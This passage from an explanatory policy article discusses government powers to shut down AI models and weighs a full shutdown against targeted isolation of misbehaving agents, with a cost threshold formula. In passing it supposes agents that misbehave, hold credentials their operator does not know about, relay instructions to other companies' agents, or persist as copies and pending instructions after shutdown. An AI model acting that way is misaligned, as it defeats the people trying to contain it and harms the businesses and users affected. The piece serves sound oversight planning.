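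The power could also go unused. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that in September President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. The Secretary of Homeland Security serves under the president and might hesitate to shut down a leading American model. A separate state power would reduce dependence on one official, but a second government could then misuse its power too.

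An American shutdown order would have little effect on a model that a foreign company develops and runs abroad. It could reach much of the industry, though, since 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, according to Newsom's order. Because of that concentration, a shutdown would also affect users in other countries, who have no say in it. Under the House bill, only the company that receives a shutdown order, not its customers, has an express right to challenge it.

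Thierer also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies only meet the government's minimum standard instead of competing to be safer. The risk is greatest if the standard is a switch that nobody has tested. California's recommendations reduce this risk by combining the shutdown power with safety standards and outside testing, and Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Even with a tested switch, the public could wrongly assume that turning off the model also cancels its agents' pending instructions and disables any copies.

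Thierer's doubt about speed is harder to answer. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion. An agent can do a lot of damage while three senior officials consult each other, so in a fast incident the company will have to act on its own. A government order would be more useful when the danger lasts for days and the company refuses to shut the model down or hesitates because of the cost.

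### One switch or targeted isolation

Much of the disagreement is about shutting down everything at once, which is often unnecessary. Targeted isolation is an alternative in which the operator suspends the affected accounts, cuts their agents off from the network and revokes the agents' credentials, while other customers keep working.

Suppose 10,000 businesses use a model, and each loses $5,000 for every hour that it is unavailable. Agents at one of them start to misbehave. A full shutdown costs the businesses $50 million an hour in total, while isolating one customer costs $5,000. But isolation may fail, in which case the operator has lost an hour and has to shut down the model anyway. If q is the probability that isolation fails and H is the harm done during that extra hour, trying isolation first is the better choice roughly when:

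q × (H + $50 million) < $50 million

If the agents could do $200 million of harm in the extra hour, isolating them first makes sense as long as the chance that isolation fails is below 20%. If they could do $10 billion of harm, that chance must be below about 0.5%. The operator should therefore shut down the whole model in the worst cases, even when isolation would probably work. The developer should agree beforehand which kinds of incident require an immediate full shutdown.

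Isolation is most likely to fail when the fault is in the model itself, because every customer then uses the same faulty model. Returning to an earlier version may then be the best response, as it was for OpenAI with GPT-4o, because customers keep a working service. Isolation can also fail if the agents have credentials the operator does not know about or have passed instructions to agents at other companies.

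A full shutdown requires less information than isolating individual agents, because the developer does not have to know which agents are at fault. Isolation also requires more preparation by everyone involved. Each agent needs its own account, so that a bank or an email provider can block it without locking out the employees it works for. The developer also needs an emergency contact at each large customer, because only the customer can revoke many of the agent's credentials and the incident may begin outside business hours.
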